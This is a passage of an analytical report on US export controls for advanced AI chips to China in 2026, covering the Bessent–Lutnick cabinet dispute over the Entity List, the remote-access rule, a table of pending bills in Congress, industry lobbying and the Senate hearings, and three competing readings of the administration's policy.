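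There are reasons for caution besides the unnamed sources and Commerce's denial that Bessent confronted Lutnick. Curi and Caputo note that Bessent and Lutnick both wanted to be treasury secretary after the 2024 election and later clashed over trade, so people close to either man might exaggerate the other's failings. The New York Times also reported that Kessler had abruptly stopped an investigation of Megaspeed after Nvidia intervened, but Catalini and Rugaber report in *Nvidia Scandal Sparks Trump Cabinet Split* that a person familiar with the investigation denied that Nvidia had intervened.

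But Bessent confirmed the main disagreement on the record on November 13. He said Treasury, the Pentagon, the State Department and Greer's office had wanted Megaspeed on the Entity List for months, and that his deputy had been pushing for it. "Commerce has the pen," he added, and said reporters would have to ask Commerce about its procedures.

Several departments formally share control of the Entity List. Commerce chairs a committee with State, Defense, Energy and, when appropriate, Treasury, and BIS's regulations let a majority add a company. With Treasury taking part, the three departments that Bessent named would have had three of the five votes. But a listing takes legal effect only when BIS publishes it, and Lutnick's Commerce Department controls the drafting and timing. Commerce could therefore delay a listing even if it might have lost the vote.

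The White House got around this for the remote-access rule by having Treasury and the National Security Council draft it. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the two offices, which credits them but also identifies them to the affected companies as responsible. Megaspeed and related companies went on the Entity List a week later.

Commerce still has to run the new system. BIS will receive the applications to rent chips to Chinese companies and review them case by case, under the procedure that reportedly let Kessler overrule other departments on the H200. Unless Treasury and the National Security Council keep watching individual decisions, officials who resisted the restrictions could approve many of the exceptions.

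Trump's role is the hardest to determine because he approved both the H200 sales and, reportedly, the action against diversion. One official told Caputo and Curi that Lutnick had previously met Trump alone to change his mind about the limits. If so, much of the policy's inconsistency comes from Trump having no fixed view on chips and being persuaded by whoever spoke to him most recently. Or he may have wanted both policies all along and left his cabinet to argue about the details.

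### The bills in Congress

Congress now pushes for denial, with support from both parties. Many of its most active members on chip controls are Republicans, including Brian Mast, who published the H200 license records, and John Moolenaar. Elizabeth Warren, a liberal Democrat, works with Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, on chip control legislation. Rogelberg reports that the Republican senator John Kennedy said Lutnick had to explain the sales "in front of God and country".

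The table shows the five main bills. The defense bill is the National Defense Authorization Act, or NDAA, which Congress has passed every year for more than six decades.

| Bill | What it would do | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Make chipmakers serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China and other countries of concern | Left out of last year's defense bill and not among this year's three additions |
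| AI OVERWATCH Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, restrict remote access and give Congress 30 days to block other licenses | Agreed for this year's defense bill, but not law |
| Chip Security Act | Require location tracking or inventory checks for advanced chips sent abroad | Agreed for this year's defense bill, but not law |
| MATCH Act | Restrict sales and servicing of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking machines, after 150 days for allies to adopt matching controls | Agreed for this year's defense bill, but not law |
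| Remote Access Security Act | Give BIS clear authority over the use of controlled chips through the cloud | Passed by the House in January 2026, but not by the Senate |

The GAIN AI Act failed in 2025 after Nvidia lobbied against it with support from the White House, according to Faisal. BIS adopted part of the idea in its January 2026 rule, which required exporters to certify that H200 sales to China would not delay any American customer's order. If the act had passed, only Congress could have repealed it, but BIS can drop its condition by issuing a new rule.

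The AI OVERWATCH Act would have the same kind of effect on Blackwell. BIS already presumes it will deny licenses to sell these chips to China, so the ban would change few decisions now. It would mainly stop Trump from changing his mind or offering Blackwells to Xi in a trade deal. WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) reported that Banks got the measure into the Senate version of the defense bill in July.

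The 30-day review may be a weaker check than it sounds. If Congress has to pass a joint resolution to stop a license, as it does to stop an arms sale, the president can veto it. In 2019 Trump vetoed three resolutions against arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and the Senate failed to override him. Members would still learn about chip sales in advance, which they could not count on in 2026.

The Chip Security Act would make one of the action plan's suggestions mandatory. Nvidia has started moving in this direction on its own. On November 30 it said that companies abroad whose main business is renting out AI chips would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. Three days later, Huang acknowledged to senators that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, Faisal reports.

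The servicing provision in the MATCH Act could affect equipment that is already in China. Advanced chipmaking machines need frequent maintenance, spare parts and software updates from the manufacturer, so a factory that loses this support will gradually produce fewer good chips. Negotiators softened the provision so that the Dutch company ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, rather than face an outright ban. ASML expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so the Dutch government has a strong interest in how BIS would use this power.

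The Remote Access Security Act still matters after the November rule because it would give BIS firmer legal authority. BIS wrote the rule under its existing authority over exported goods, and companies may challenge how far that authority reaches. The House passed the bill by 369 votes to 22, but if the Senate does not act before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill. The AI OVERWATCH Act would address some of the same issues if it passes with the defense bill.

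Morrison Foerster noted predictions that Congress would scrutinize chip diversion intensely. The bills have support from both parties, so their prospects probably depend less on the November elections than on this deadline.

### Resistance and the hearings

In September, Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the defense bill (Mills, 2026, *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*). Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argued for passing the bill without them to avoid harming the American chip industry (2026, *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*). China also objected, calling the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

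The last obstacle among congressional leaders was Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee. He first supported the measures on December 3, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His committee questioned Huang shortly afterward. Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his earlier bill and was now claiming to support it. If Nvidia has really changed sides, the bills have lost their most powerful opponent.

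Lutnick had agreed to appear before the same committee on December 10 but withdrew. Scott called this "troubling and potentially telling" and ordered that documents about Nvidia, Megaspeed and the server maker Super Micro be preserved, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to Testify on Nvidia Chip Exports* (2026). Lutnick has since promised to testify on December 17. The U.S. Department of Commerce called his appearance voluntary. The committee issued a subpoena the same day, according to Carter's *Senate banking committee subpoenas Howard Lutnick* (2026).

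### Three readings of the record

Morrison Foerster's lawyers write that BIS has expanded its controls on advanced computing since October 2022, "albeit in fits and starts", to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies. The retained equipment controls, the stricter foundry rules and the remote access rule all support this view.

This reading does not fit the H200 well. An interruption should end with a return to the earlier policy, but the January rule is still in force after almost a year, and Bessent sees no need to tighten it. The trend also looks steadier when measured in rules than in chips. BIS has issued many small restrictions since 2025, but one change in its review policy made room for almost 880,000 chips.

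Others think the doctrine itself changed. CNAS described a marked shift in 2025 from restricting chips to promoting American AI abroad, and Lutnick and Sacks argued for selling chips to China itself. The H200 sales fit this view well. The refusal to sell Blackwells also fits, because Lutnick never proposed selling China the best chips.

The remote access rule is hard to reconcile with the market-share argument, because a government that believed the argument should have welcomed rentals, at least with good oversight. BIS also never used the argument to justify the H200 rule, where one would most expect it. The argument may reflect what some officials believed in 2025 better than what the administration as a whole did in 2026.

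Critics of the sales tend to see the policy as a series of deals with no doctrine behind them. Chris McGuire calls the H200 policy strategically incoherent, and Raja Krishnamoorthi said the payments made security principles look negotiable. The lack of a doctrine would explain the reversals on the H20 and chip-design software, as well as the 25% tariff, which doesn't help deny China chips or increase US market share.

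This reading does not explain why the administration never offered to trade away some controls. China wanted access to high-bandwidth memory, but the administration kept the ban through two years of talks. Trump's officials also issued the remote access rule three days before he met Xi, when it was more likely to lose him a concession than to win one. Defenders of this reading could reply that the administration imposed the rule to trade it away later, as it did with the restriction on chip-design software. The trade truce expires on January 10, 2027, and existing data centers need licenses by February 17. If Washington suspends the rule in return for more rare earths before then, the reply will look much stronger.
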